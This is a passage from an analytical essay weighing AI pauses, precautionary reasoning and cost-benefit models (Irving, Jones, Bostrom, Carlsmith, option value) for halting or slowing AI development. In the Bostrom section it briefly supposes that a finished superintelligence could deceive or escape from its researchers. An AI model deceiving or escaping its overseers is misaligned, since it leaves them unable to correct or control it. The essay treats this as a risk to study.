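A permanent pause doubles the danger if rivals keep racing. On these numbers, it lowers the overall risk only if they are more than 57% likely to follow. A company that resumes when nobody follows loses only part of its lead, so a temporary pause is worth trying if rivals are more than 25% likely to follow.

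The bottom row is close to what Geoffrey Irving defends in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (2026). He says that Alexander attacked a weak version of the idea and admitted this late in his post. In Irving's version, a leading company announces that it has stopped its largest training runs, and perhaps smaller experiments aimed at making models more capable. It moves the staff to safety work and products instead of dismissing them, and it resumes training if others do not follow. A company can also define the pause to suit its own teams, which is much easier than negotiating a definition that works for everybody.

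This answers much of Decker's objection, because a limited pause risks only part of the lead. But the company still has to decide whether its rivals have stopped, and a rival could pause in public while training in secret. Irving similarly argues, against Alexander, that persuading companies to promise a conditional pause is not necessarily easier than persuading them to pause. A conditional promise commits them to act on ambiguous evidence about a strategic situation, which companies don't usually do.

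*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as writing that American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. Anthropic had put off training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to improve its security and the model's alignment (how well its goals match the ones its makers intend). One commenter wondered whether this was a real sacrifice, since the company might have been between training runs anyway and could use the computers for something else. Another replied that someone would expose a fake pause. Either way, the announcement shows that a company in the race can announce a short pause, but six weeks is poor evidence about how rivals would respond to a pause of six months.

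Trailing companies may also be unable to keep up their speed alone. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues argue in *How to pace the US frontier* (2026) that slowing American companies would slow Chinese ones too. Chinese companies train their models partly on the outputs of American models, a practice called distillation, and could also steal American models and algorithms. If the leaders stopped improving, there would be less to copy. That weakens the claim that a pause hands over the whole lead, although a company close behind could still catch up before it ran out of things to copy.

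The time gained by a pause may not be useful. An earlier essay, *AI pause will likely backfire*, argues that safety research needs powerful models to study. Before OpenAI launched GPT-3 in 2020, alignment researchers had nothing like a general intelligence to experiment on, and spent their time on theory, philosophical arguments and toy experiments. This is a fair warning about stopping early, but researchers in a 2026 pause would have far more capable models than anyone had in 2019. They would also have time to study models that companies now replace within months.

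Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks many years of slowdown are needed to make the risk very small. America's lead over China is much shorter than that, so he wants an international agreement. He would pause as soon as possible, to buy time and show China that America is serious, and then negotiate. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, he would resume as slowly as possible without losing. If three years were needed, Anthropic's six-week pause would be about 4% of that, so a short pause by one company is valuable mainly for what it might lead others to do.

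Decker also objects that we will never know for certain that AI is safe, so a pause that lasts until we do would be permanent. But he adds that we can never prove that two people understand each other either, and we get by because communication works well enough. If "well enough" is an acceptable standard for releasing a model, it should also be acceptable for ending a pause.

Buterin objects to Plan C on moral grounds. Each side in a conflict tends to think it is the good side, and he wants people to act in ways that would make the world better if everyone acted that way. Plan C does badly by this standard because several companies can each speed up in the belief that they are the most careful, when at most one of them is right. The 20% in the top row of the matrix is also the figure that a company is most likely to misjudge in its own favor.

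*Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026) quotes a reply in which Alexander repeats that he would prefer a mutual pause or, failing that, a pause among the most careful companies. He objects only to surrendering when both fail, which he compares to a country giving up its nuclear weapons while its enemies keep theirs, or good people deserting the Ukrainian army because war is evil. Pace instead compares joining the race to a group of citizens who see drug cartels arming to overthrow the Mexican government and arm themselves to overthrow it first, planning to arrest the cartels and then restore democracy. A government that managed to stop one of these groups would be unlikely to reward the other.

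The two sets of analogies differ in how much it matters who builds the technology. A nuclear arsenal may be much less dangerous if a peaceful country holds it than if an aggressor does. If nobody knows how to control superintelligence, good intentions make less difference. Suppose the careful company's own chance of causing a catastrophe is 35% instead of 20%, and a less careful rival's is still 40%. A permanent pause is then worthwhile if the chance that others would follow is above 14%, rather than above 57%. So people who agree about how rivals would behave can still disagree about unilateral pauses because they disagree about how hard superintelligence is to control.

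Mowshowitz also distinguishes between everyone following SURA and one more person following it. He accepts that an extreme form could damage Plan C. He thinks the effect of a modest form is uncertain but expects it to help even under Plan C. That is plausible for an employee who resigns and explains why, since the company will usually hire someone else and keep its lead, but less plausible for a whole company that stops for good.

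### Remedies that could cause a catastrophe

A precaution can create danger, as when a pause lets a reckless company win. In the running example, the break-even probability is 5% if acting removes a fifth of the danger. If acting also adds one percentage point to the chance of an equally bad catastrophe, it adds an expected loss of 0.01 × 1,000, or 10 units, to the 10 units we lose by taking the precaution. Acting still saves 200*p* on average, so *p* now has to be above 20/200, and the break-even probability rises to 10%.

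In general, if acting adds a probability *q* of an equal catastrophe, the condition for acting becomes

*p* > *C*/(*rL*) + *q*/*r*

The added term does not contain *L*. With an effectiveness of 0.2 and a cost of 10, this is what happens as the catastrophe gets worse:

| Loss from catastrophe | Break-even if acting is safe | Break-even if acting adds a 1% chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 5% | 10% |
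| 10,000 | 0.5% | 5.5% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.005% | 5.005% |

A big enough catastrophe justifies almost any safe precaution, but if the precaution is itself dangerous, the break-even probability never falls below 5%, however much is at stake. Counting future generations, for example, makes both catastrophes worse by the same amount, so the comparison between them doesn't change. The danger a precaution adds also counts for more when the precaution is less likely to work, because we divide the added danger, *q*, by the chance of success, *r*. One percentage point of added danger raises the break-even probability by one point if the precaution always works and by ten points if it works one time in ten.

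The philosopher Neil Manson raised a more general form of this problem in 2002. According to Turner and Hartzell, he found that every version of the precautionary principle has three parts: a kind of damage, a standard of evidence that the activity might cause the damage, and a remedy. Manson called the version in which the bare possibility of catastrophic damage is enough to require the remedy the "catastrophe principle". Craven's first grid relies on a very similar principle.

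Manson's objection comes from the debate over Pascal's wager, where it is called the *many-gods objection*. Pascal considered only the Christian God, but other gods are possible too, and some might punish the people who took his advice. Turner and Hartzell describe a god who rewards those who follow the evidence and severely punishes anyone who adopts a belief as insurance:

| | The Christian God exists | The god of evidence exists | No god exists |
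|---|---|---|---|
| **Believe, as insurance** | Infinite gain | Infinite loss | Some inconvenience |
| **Follow the evidence** | Infinite loss | Infinite gain | No inconvenience |

If a bare possibility is enough to require action, Pascal's reader must both believe, to escape a god who punishes disbelief, and not believe, to escape a god who punishes belief. Manson argued that the catastrophe principle has the same defect, because any remedy might also lead to catastrophe in the long run. His example is a far-fetched chain of events in which emissions cuts lead to nuclear war. Someone who demands cuts because warming might be catastrophic must also oppose them, because the cuts might be catastrophic too.

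The legal scholar Cass Sunstein makes the same point with more ordinary hazards. Precautions are often risky themselves, so a principle that forbids every serious risk can forbid both taking a precaution and not taking it. A country that restricts nuclear power to avoid accidents, for example, may burn more coal. The philosopher Steve Clarke applied the objection to calls to restrict research on AI, nanotechnology and genetic engineering because of possible catastrophes. He concluded that versions of the precautionary principle strong enough to support major restrictions lead to contradictory advice, while weaker versions that avoid the contradiction do not support such restrictions.

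People make similar arguments about pausing AI. In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, wolajacy (2026) argues that progress depends on investment momentum that would be hard to restart, so a pause now could mean that nobody ever builds superintelligence, an outcome wolajacy considers worse than a moderate risk of extinction. A few weeks earlier, in *Live disagreements with people around me* (2026), Katja Grace, who studies the risks of AI, had called the risk of not restarting for an extremely long time low, because if AI is so valuable, "you're probably not going to forget about it". She also thinks that badly designed rules would mostly slow AI down by accident, which is a small harm compared with failing to stop a dangerous system. Both of her points are reasonable for rules that apply to everyone, but they do not address the danger Decker describes, a rule that slows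 only the careful developers.

### Which dangers count

Manson's objection defeats any argument that treats a bare possibility as sufficient reason to act. The natural response is to require, as one version of the precautionary principle does, preliminary evidence that the activity would cause the harm and some reason to think the harm would be severe. Turner and Hartzell point out that nobody has said how much evidence is enough. A very low standard would cover every activity and every remedy, while a very high one would exclude the uncertain dangers the principle was meant for. They doubt that anyone can make the principle precise without making it implausible.

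That is a serious problem for a rule that is supposed to work without probabilities. It is less serious for someone who compares expected values, because they can use evidence to raise or lower a probability and don't need it to pass a fixed threshold. Rendall can therefore defend Pascalian reasoning about the climate against Manson, since the evidence that burning more fuel could bring ruin is much stronger than the evidence that cutting emissions could. For most choices, we have no more reason to fear acting than not acting, so the far-fetched stories on each side give no reason to prefer either.

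Rendall uses this to support the philosopher Hans Jonas, who held that we should give prophecies of doom more weight than prophecies of bliss when humanity's survival is at stake. Jonas meant well-grounded possibilities, "different from mere fearful fantasies". Rendall thinks we should treat Jonas's principle as a rule of thumb for only a few dangers. If every conceivable threat to humanity qualified, as Nordhaus warned, it could be rational to start preventive wars over distant and barely visible shifts in power.

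One of Rendall's examples is about a war that was meant as a precaution. An American senator in 2003 hears three advisers on Iraq. One says that Saddam Hussein has weapons of mass destruction and will probably use them, another that he has them but can be deterred, and the last that he has none and can be kept from getting any. The senator gives the first adviser a 40% chance of being right and the others 30% each. The first view is the most likely single view, but there is a 60% chance that war would be a mistake, so Rendall says the senator should vote against it. (This treats the two possible mistakes as about equally bad. If failing to fight would be much worse than fighting needlessly, a 40% chance could be enough.)

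We can apply the same test to each way of acting on AI, as long as we hold evidence against a precaution to the same standard as evidence for the danger. There is no good evidence that required testing would cause a catastrophe. A long pause by one careful company plausibly could, because Decker's mechanism is simple, the leads are only months long, and a rival needs no unusual motive to keep going. That is enough to include a *q* in the calculation for such a pause, but not enough to say how large it is. A treaty that covered all the leading developers would remove most of this danger, but could add others, such as secret projects that outsiders can't inspect.

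Turner and Hartzell raise another difficulty, which applies even to harmless precautions. They consider a principle that requires people to take the precautions they judge most effective, partly because some precautions are only for show. But we can hardly know which precautions are most effective if we do not understand how the activity causes the harm. With AI, the disputes that make *p* uncertain also make *r* uncertain. Nobody has measured how much any of the precautions in the first table would reduce the chance of extinction, and nobody can run an experiment to find out. The evidence is indirect, such as how often tests catch bad behaviour in current models, or whether rivals respond when one company slows down.

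### Whether safety work makes the eventual failure worse

In *AI Safety*, Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne present a seemingly sound argument that would count against safety measures generally. They treat it as a puzzle because its conclusion is implausible. In their example, you are watching a rock climber who you are certain will fall. When she is four feet up, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. Chalk will help her climb higher but will not stop her from falling eventually. Without it she will fall now and break a few bones, but with it she may fall from a height that kills her, so you should not give her the chalk.

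They then apply the same reasoning to AI in four premises:

1. A safety failure is certain to happen. By "failure" they mean an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.
2. The more powerful we expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse we should expect the world to be.
3. Safety measures raise the level of power we should expect AI to have at its first failure.
4. We should not do something if we expect it to make things worse.

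It follows that we should not provide the safety measures. The argument does not apply to sterilising surgical instruments or locking a front door, because these precautions don't make scalpels or burglars more dangerous over time. For AI, it applies best to work that lets companies build and sell more powerful systems, for instance by fixing small failures that would otherwise put customers off.

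Cappelen and colleagues argue that safety measures cannot be relied on to prevent the failure altogether, because every safety mechanism depends on something fallible, such as a programmer, a regulator or a switch that has to cut the power. Each further gain in reliability is also harder to achieve, just as hitting the centre of a dartboard is harder than hitting the board, while doing damage requires no such precision. Using AI to make AI safe might help safety keep pace with the danger on average, but the danger could still get ahead for a while, and the later this happened, the more powerful the AI would be.

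These points show that perfect safety is unlikely if AI's capacity for harm grows without limit, but they show less if that capacity has a limit. Cappelen and colleagues concede in a footnote that if there is a worst possible fall, the argument applies only until the climber reaches a height that might be fatal. Above that height, chalk can only give her more time. If companies are already close to building AI that could kill everyone, delaying the first failure does little to make it worse, and the extra years might be enough to find a better solution.

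The second of the four premises, that the *first* failure determines how the world will go, is the weakest. The climber's broken bones end her climb, but a disaster caused by AI might not end AI development, particularly if several companies and countries were competing. After the *Challenger* disaster, NASA grounded its shuttles for less than three years, and it lost another crew in 2003. If companies repair the fault and carry on, we suffer both the early failure and the later one.

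Suppose that an early failure causes a loss of 100 and a late one a loss of 1,000. Without safety measures the early failure is certain. With them, AI gets past the early stage, and the only possible failure is the late one:

| Assumptions | Expected loss without safety measures | Expected loss with them |
|---|---|---|
| An early failure stops development, and safety measures only delay failure | 100 | 1,000 |
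| Safety measures prevent failure altogether half the time | 100 | 500 |
| There is a 50% chance that the late failure follows the early one | 600 | 1,000 |
| Both of the last two | 600 | 500 |

The conclusion holds if we change either assumption alone, which supports Cappelen and colleagues' claim that their argument is robust, but changing both assumptions reverses the conclusion. The argument is not absurd, but it requires us to be both pessimistic about safety measures and quite optimistic about how the world would respond to an early disaster that killed thousands of people.

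It also compares only two choices, giving the climber chalk and refusing it. If she is certain to fall, and a higher fall is worse, it is best to persuade her to climb down. For AI, that means stopping or slowing the increase in its power, and the premises give no reason against this. Someone who accepts them all has a reason to distrust safety research that helps companies build more powerful AI, and a fairly strong reason to want a treaty.

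## The cost of acting on a false alarm

In the running example, the assumed loss is 10 units from a false alarm and 1,000 from a catastrophe. People who argue for caution about AI often treat the loss from a false alarm as small without estimating it. Bengio describes it as finding the cure for cancer a bit later, and LaBossiere leaves that cell of the matrix blank.

The loss depends on why the alarm was false. AI might be harmless because it never becomes very powerful, or it might become extremely powerful and do what we want. The Stanford economist Charles Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, points out that the largest benefits and the worst dangers are likely to come together, since both require very capable AI. The false-alarm column therefore splits in two:

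| | AI stays modest | AI is powerful and controllable | AI is powerful and uncontrollable |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Halt** | We lose some useful products | We lose rapid growth and many cures | We avoid the catastrophe |
| **Continue** | We get some useful products | We get rapid growth and many cures | Catastrophe |

The more someone expects from AI, the more they stand to lose if it is halted over a false alarm, so someone who thinks AI is overrated has little economic reason to fear a halt.

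### What a halt could take away

The American economy has grown about 2% a year per person for 150 years, and Jones supposes that AI might raise this to 10%. If a one-year pause kept growth at 2% for that year, people would be about 7% poorer in every later year than without the pause. That is as bad as a severe recession, although they would reach any given level of wealth only about ten months later.

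Delays to medical progress probably matter more. Bostrom (2026) notes in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that about 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year. If AI would eventually have prevented every death, a one-year delay would lead to 62 million more deaths, about the same as the expected deaths from a 0.8% risk of killing all eight billion people. So even on this extreme assumption, a one-year pause that cuts the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be expected to save more lives than it loses. If AI would eventually have prevented only one death in ten, a cut of 0.08 points would be enough to offset the deaths from delay. But if the alarm is false, the pause saves nobody, and the deaths from delay still happen.

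A country that halts may also lose its competitive position. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, gives an example with two countries. If yours builds superintelligence first, there is a 50% chance of extinction, and if your rival does, the chance is 60%. If both go slowly, it is 10%. When your rival is racing, you have good reason to race too, because winning lowers the risk and gives you more influence over the world that follows. When your rival is going slowly, racing adds 40 percentage points to the risk, and the extra influence may not be worth it. This differs from a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by refusing to cooperate whatever the other does. So if both countries keep a treaty, neither loses much influence, while a country that halts alone on a false alarm gives up its lead for nothing. Carlsmith accepts that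 a government may still race if it thinks the danger is imaginary.

An international halt would also need someone to enforce it. Carlsmith worries mainly that such a halt could concentrate power and cede ground to authoritarian regimes. Forbidding progress would be relatively easy, but most people who want a halt also want safety research to continue and development to resume once it is safe, so some body would have to decide which research and new systems to allow. Carlsmith doubts that countries could run such a body without sharing their algorithms, which would bring AI development under more central control. Bostrom adds that a national ban with an exemption for security could push AI work into the military, where the public has less oversight.

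These problems grow as a halt goes on. Computing is fairly easy to control today because advanced chips come from a very specific supply chain, but algorithms are harder to monitor. As algorithms improve, a dangerous system needs fewer chips, so inspectors have to watch smaller and smaller computers.

Some people object to this loss of freedom in itself. The blogger Manton Reece (2026), who was not sure he agreed, quotes the newsletter Stratechery, whose writer would rather "roll the dice" than accept national or global regulation of intelligence, because "Surviving isn't everything; living freely counts for an awful lot as well." It is reasonable to value freedom, but the gamble would put everyone at risk, including people who would rather survive. An AI that escaped human control could also end everyone's freedom, so the loss of liberty belongs in both rows of the matrix.

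| Measure | Growth and medicine | Competitive position | Power and liberty |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Safety research** | Money and researchers' time | Little effect | Little effect |
| **Required testing** | A short delay for each model | A small loss if rivals do not test | Paperwork that large companies can afford more easily |
| **A pause by the leading company** | A delay of months | The company's lead | Little effect |
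| **A national moratorium** | A delay for as long as it lasts | A large loss if other countries continue | State control of large computers, perhaps with a military exemption |
| **A worldwide ban** | Probably the longest delay | Little loss unless someone cheats | International control of computing everywhere |

The loss from a false alarm is therefore small for the first two measures, even without counting any side benefits, and potentially enormous for the last two.

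### Jones on growth and extinction

Jones asks how much risk of extinction would be worth accepting for faster growth. In his first model, AI raises growth to 10% a year, but each year of using it carries a 1% chance of killing everyone. (He says that he made up the 1%.)

To compare the gain from AI with the risk, he needs a value for a year of life. Standard American estimates put it at about $250,000, or roughly six times an average person's annual consumption. If the risk is 1% a year, one more year of AI loses 1% of six years' consumption, or 0.06 years' worth, and gains 0.10, so it is worth having. If the risk is 2% a year, the loss is 0.12, which exceeds the gain, so by this calculation we should stop at once.

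With a risk of 1% we should start, but not continue forever. As people get richer, another year of life becomes more valuable to them compared with more consumption. In this model they should stop when a year of life is worth ten years' consumption, because the loss is then 1% of ten, or 0.10, the same as the gain. How soon that happens depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which economists measure with a number called γ (gamma):

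| γ | What extra consumption is worth | Years of using AI | Consumption at the end | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Every doubling adds the same amount of wellbeing | 40 | 55 times today's | 33% |
| 2 | Wellbeing has a ceiling one sixth above today's level | 4.5 | 1.57 times today's | 4% |
| 3 | The ceiling is one twelfth above today's level | 2.4 | 1.27 times today's | 2% |

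If γ is 1, we should accept a one-in-three chance of extinction to become 55 times richer. If γ is 2, even infinite wealth would make life only a sixth better than it is now, which justifies much less risk.

Jones's second model has a single risk that we take once, when we adopt AI. The alternative is never to adopt it, in which case consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year, for a life expectancy of 100 years. AI might raise growth to 10% or deliver infinite consumption immediately, and it might also halve the death rate. This table shows the highest risk of extinction worth accepting in each case:

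| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth and half the deaths | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption and half the deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 27% | 2.6% | 27% |

If today's wellbeing is 6 and infinite consumption would raise it to 7, then infinite consumption would be worth a one-in-seven risk, or 14%, compared with staying at today's level forever. But people would also get richer without AI, which halves the advantage and brings the acceptable risk down to the 7.1%.

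Medical progress raises the acceptable risk much more than wealth does. A person who already has plenty gains little from having more, but an extra year of life does not lose its value in the same way. A lower death rate can also directly offset the added risk of dying in a catastrophe, so halving the death rate raises the acceptable risk from 4.9% to 29% when γ is 2.

These figures are break-even probabilities for giving up AI altogether, if doing so removes the whole risk. When γ is 2 and AI brings only growth, the threshold is about equal to the median surveyed researcher's 5%. If AI also brings the medical gains, the threshold rises above Hinton's 10% to 20% but stays below Turner's and Irving's estimates. People who agree about the danger can therefore disagree about a halt if they expect AI to extend our lives by different amounts.

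Giving more weight to future generations widens this disagreement. Jones tests this by lowering the discount rate in the case of infinite consumption with γ at 2. If AI does not affect the death rate, the acceptable risk falls from 7.1% to 3.1%, because extinction now destroys more value. If AI halves the death rate, the acceptable risk rises from 30% to 91%, because every later generation also lives longer. Jones explains this effect by imagining a world where the same number of people are born each year. If they live twice as long, twice as many are alive at once, and someone who adds up everyone's wellbeing would accept a 50% risk of extinction for that. By that measure, having twice as many children would bring the same benefit without AI, which suggests that the result depends more on population ethics than on medicine.

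Jones also treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of people. Anyone who thinks extinction is worse than the sum of the individual deaths, because it also ends humanity, should accept less risk than the table allows. The second model compares adopting AI now with never adopting it, although Jones recognises that it may be best to wait while the risk falls. Houlden (2024), in *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'*, added the option of waiting and, after correcting a coding error in August 2025, found that a pause is best for some input values.

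### Jones on how much to spend

In a later paper, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), Jones assumes that companies will build advanced AI and asks how much people should pay to make it safer. US agencies value a life at about $10 million when they write safety rules. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than a year's output per person ($85,000). During the Covid-19 pandemic, Americans gave up nearly 4% of a year's output in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3%.

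Jones's main example has a one-time 1% risk of extinction, ten years from now. Half of that risk cannot be removed, and each year's worth of output spent on the other half would halve what remains of it. Jones calculates that people in the model, who care only about their own lives, should spend 15.8% of output every year for ten years, which would lower the risk from 1% to 0.67%.

This level of spending seems far too high by Jones's own figures. Removing a third of a percentage point of risk is worth about $33,000 per person at $10 million a life, but ten years of spending at that rate would cost about $134,000. The model appears to include the safety gained from ten years of spending but the cost of only one. With all ten years' costs included, even the first $85,000 of spending, equal to a year's output per person, would not be justified, because it removes only a quarter of a percentage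 point of risk, worth $25,000. If the risk were 5%, the same $85,000 would remove 1.25 points, worth $125,000, and would be justified.

Jones also ran ten million simulations with different values for the risk, the effect of spending and the value of life. On average, the best level of spending was 8.1% of output a year. It was at least 1% in about two thirds of the simulations and zero in the remaining third, mostly when the risk was low and spending did little to reduce it. These results have the same problem as the main example, so they are probably too high as well.

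A smaller programme is easier to defend. Spending 1% of output for one year costs about $850 per person, which we lose if the alarm is false. If we value a life at $10 million, the programme would need to lower the risk of extinction by 0.0085 percentage points to be worthwhile. Nobody knows whether it would, but that reduction is small compared with the risk itself, which many experts put at several per cent.

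This calculation ignores future generations. In *Longtermism's Limited Role*, Shulman and Thornley think that a democratic government should not base its case on future generations, because counting everyone who might ever live would justify imposing extreme sacrifices on people alive now, which voters would not accept. Shulman and Thornley argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already shows that governments should spend much more on preventing catastrophes.

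### Bostrom on when to launch

People who oppose AI development often compare it to Russian roulette. Bostrom thinks it is more like risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient, because ageing will kill everyone now alive unless someone finds a way to stop it.

He first compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. Without it, he assumes, people have 40 years left on average. If it works, medicine keeps everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, and at a 20-year-old's death rate people would live about 1,400 more years. If *x* is the risk that the launch kills everyone, launching gives a longer expected life when

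(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any risk below 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%.

The 97% is not a reason to hurry, because the choice is rarely between now and never. Bostrom next supposes that safety research removes a fixed share of the remaining risk every year. Waiting makes the launch safer, but 2.5% of people die each year in the meantime. Let *m* be that death rate, *n* the much lower rate after a successful launch, and *k* the rate at which research reduces the risk. By Bostrom's formula, it is best to launch when the risk has fallen to (*m* − *n*)/(*m* + *k*):

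| Share of the risk that research removes each year | Launch when the risk is down to | Wait if the risk is now 5% | Wait if it is 20% | Wait if it is 50% | Wait if it is 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | None | None | None | 14 years |
| 10% | 19% | None | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

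In the second row, a risk of 19% falls by about two percentage points in the next year. If the launch waits that year, 2.5% of people die in the meantime, but about a fifth of them would have died in a failed launch anyway, so the gain and the loss from waiting are roughly equal. Launching early is the better choice if research is very slow, because waiting achieves little, or very fast, because the risk is soon low.

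Bostrom is known for defending speed, but his analysis implies that someone who shares Irving's 50% estimate of the risk and expects research to remove a tenth of it each year should wait more than nine years. Discounting the future by 3% a year lengthens the wait to 11 years, because the centuries of extra life then count for less.

The best pauses are much shorter in a more detailed version of the model, in which safety research goes fastest once the finished system exists. In one scenario, the system is five years away and would carry a 50% risk if launched today. Research removes 5% of the remaining risk per year until the system is ready, then 70% a year for the first few months, 25% a year for the next year, and 5% a year after that. The best pause once the system is ready is about 16 months. If we could also choose how fast to develop it, we should finish it immediately and then pause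 for the same 16 months, a policy Bostrom sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

The advice to hurry depends on that burst of fast research. Researchers plausibly learn more from the real system than from weaker ones, but a finished superintelligence could also deceive or escape from them, which would make the period when they learn the most also the most dangerous. A developer that hurries may also be unable to pause without falling behind if the race is close.

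In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom counts only people who are alive now. A reader on LessWrong objected that ordinary people also care about other things, such as the world not ending. The reply was that a view limited to existing people can be one part of a more complete ethics, and is worth studying separately. This limit greatly affects the result. If civilisation could last a million years, delaying superintelligence by a century would take up a ten-thousandth of that time, so someone who counts all future people equally might accept the delay for a tiny reduction in risk. Bostrom argued in 2003 that very long delays could be justified in this way.

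The interests of people alive now also differ. Bostrom thinks the old and the sick should generally prefer an earlier launch because they have little time to wait, and the poor because they have less to lose and more to gain. Jones finds the same difference between rich and poor. In *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* (2021), an earlier model of the timing, Binder concluded that a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity, but that selfish people should accept a higher risk, since they will miss the benefits if they wait too long.

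### Whether a halt could be undone

In her November 2026 post, Katja Grace calls the stakes of over-regulating AI "minuscule" compared with the stakes of under-regulating it. She is right about a short delay if the risk is substantial. Under the most extreme assumption above, a year of needless delay results in 62 million deaths, while a 10% risk of extinction means 800 million expected deaths. But a needless delay of 13 years would result in about as many deaths as the risk, and a permanent halt would result in far more. So her claim depends partly on her other claim that we would probably start developing AI again.

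Grace compares people who fear a permanent halt to someone on fire who does not want her to put out the fire for fear of never being warm again. She suspects these people trust the present generation too much and later generations too little.

wolajacy's objection, published 20 days later, was that investment would be hard to restart. A pause could frighten investors away and begin an "AI winter", a long period with little money or progress. The only force left driving AI forward would then be Moore's law, the long-run improvement in computer chips.

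This shows that a short pause could become a long one, but not that it would be permanent. If the price of computing halves every two years, it falls about a thousandfold in 20 years, and many companies could then afford a project that needs an enormous investment today. Funding for AI also fell sharply in the 1970s and again around 1990, and it recovered both times. A delay of 20 years would still be a terrible loss if the alarm was false, and most people who were old when it began would die before it ended.

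A legal halt to AI development could last longer than an economic slump. Bostrom describes how a halt might continue without anyone choosing to make it permanent. At each planned launch date, the risk is immediate and the benefits are distant, so the people in charge might postpone the launch again. Or each successive group of decision-makers might be young and healthy enough to prefer waiting a few more decades.

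He thinks some kinds of pause are more likely than others to become permanent. If a leading company pauses to use its lead for safety work, the pause ends by itself once a competitor catches up. A government moratorium can last longer, especially if a political movement has made the idea of superintelligence shameful. A strictly enforced worldwide ban is the hardest to escape because development couldn't continue in any country.

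The historical record gives some support to both Grace and her critics. *The history, epistemology and strategy of technological restraint* reports that societies have delayed or given up a surprising variety of technologies, including some that looked strategically valuable and almost inevitable. We probably underestimate how often this happens, since it is hard to study technologies that nobody used. These cases suggest that a halt is possible, but also that it could become permanent, because some of the technologies never came back.

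### Option value

In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher studied the choice between developing a wild area and leaving it alone. Once developed, the area cannot be restored if we later learn that it was worth more as wilderness, but if we leave it alone, we can still develop it later. They showed that the ability to decide later, with better information, has a value of its own, which economists call *option value*. The expected gains from an irreversible project should therefore exceed its expected losses by enough to make up for the lost option.

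Suppose that AI has a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe with a loss of 1,000, and otherwise brings a gain of 100. Waiting a year reduces the gain to 90. After the year we build it unless we have learned that it is dangerous:

| Choice | Calculation | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Never build | | 0 |
| Build now | (0.95 × 100) − (0.05 × 1,000) | 45 |
| Wait and learn nothing | (0.95 × 90) − (0.05 × 1,000) | 35.5 |
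| Wait, with tests that catch half of dangerous systems | (0.95 × 90) − (0.025 × 1,000) | 60.5 |
| Wait and learn for certain | 0.95 × 90 | 85.5 |

Building now is better than never building, but waiting is better still if it brings useful information and we can start again afterwards. If tests catch half of dangerous systems, waiting is better than building now only if the chance that the pause becomes permanent is below 26%. If tests would tell us for certain whether a system is dangerous, the threshold rises to 47%.

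Bostrom finds something similar when he adds safety tests to his model. The best plan is then to launch sooner if the system passes and later if it fails, instead of choosing a date in advance. In the scenario with five years to go, tests lengthen the average wait from 1.3 years to 3.2 and reduce the average risk at launch from 20% to 17%. In another scenario, they shorten the wait from 6.3 years to 4.2, at a slightly higher risk. The tests improve the expected outcome in both scenarios, provided that people base the launch date on the results.

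Developers learn by building slightly stronger systems as well as by waiting. What they learn from building is a reason to continue if they can stop in time when something goes wrong.

Cass Sunstein has used option value to defend paying extra to avoid irreversible harm, but he accepts that precautions can also cause irreversible losses, such as the money spent on one that proves unnecessary. With AI, extinction is irreversible, and so is publishing a dangerous model that anyone can copy. But if a pause delays a medical treatment, the resulting deaths are irreversible too, and an agency with power over the world's computers may be hard to abolish. Option value favours waiting only if building would close off more options than waiting would. That is likely for a pause of a few months before releasing a powerful system, but much less clear for a ban with no agreed way to end it.

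Carlsmith proposes to "build the brakes", or create the ability to slow AI development before deciding whether to use it. This would preserve the option while giving up much less than a halt would. He thinks a wiser and better-coordinated civilisation would probably already be holding back a good deal, and he would make it illegal for a company to take a meaningful risk of killing everyone unless a neutral party had certified that its system met clear safety standards. The brakes are also dangerous, because a government that can shut down data centres to prevent a catastrophe can also do it to silence a rival. Carlsmith accepts that we may learn that even the best available way of holding back AI is worse than going ahead, despite a significant remaining risk of losing control.

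## How the public has received such arguments

Greg Craven's climate video is probably the most widely seen decision matrix argument. Its view count measures how often people played it, but there is much less evidence about whether it persuaded them.

Reported view counts for Craven's video differ. The 2009 figure was about seven and a half million views, but six years later Berbeco, in *This Week on Friday Flicks*, gave two lower ones, "6+ million" people and "almost seven million views". YouTube totals rarely fall that far, so the 2009 figure may include copies of the video or some of Craven's later ones. Kern (2009), in *A Heated Debate*, counted 78 later videos, so the total for all of Craven's videos was presumably higher. There were fewer viewers than views, since some people watched more than once.

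Berbeco worked for the National Center for Science Education, an American non-profit that supports the teaching of evolution and climate science. The center gave Craven one of its Friend of the Planet awards for 2015, partly for "capturing the attention of an easily distracted world". Berbeco left open whether the video was persuasive. She asked her readers whether it was an effective way to take on the most fervent climate deniers, and whether a method Craven used with high school students would also work with adults.

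Craven told Kern that the main criticism from both sides was that he "went too easy on the other side". But people who write to the maker of a video are unusual among its viewers, so we can infer little from their complaints about the millions who watched it and didn't write.

### Critics who accepted climate science

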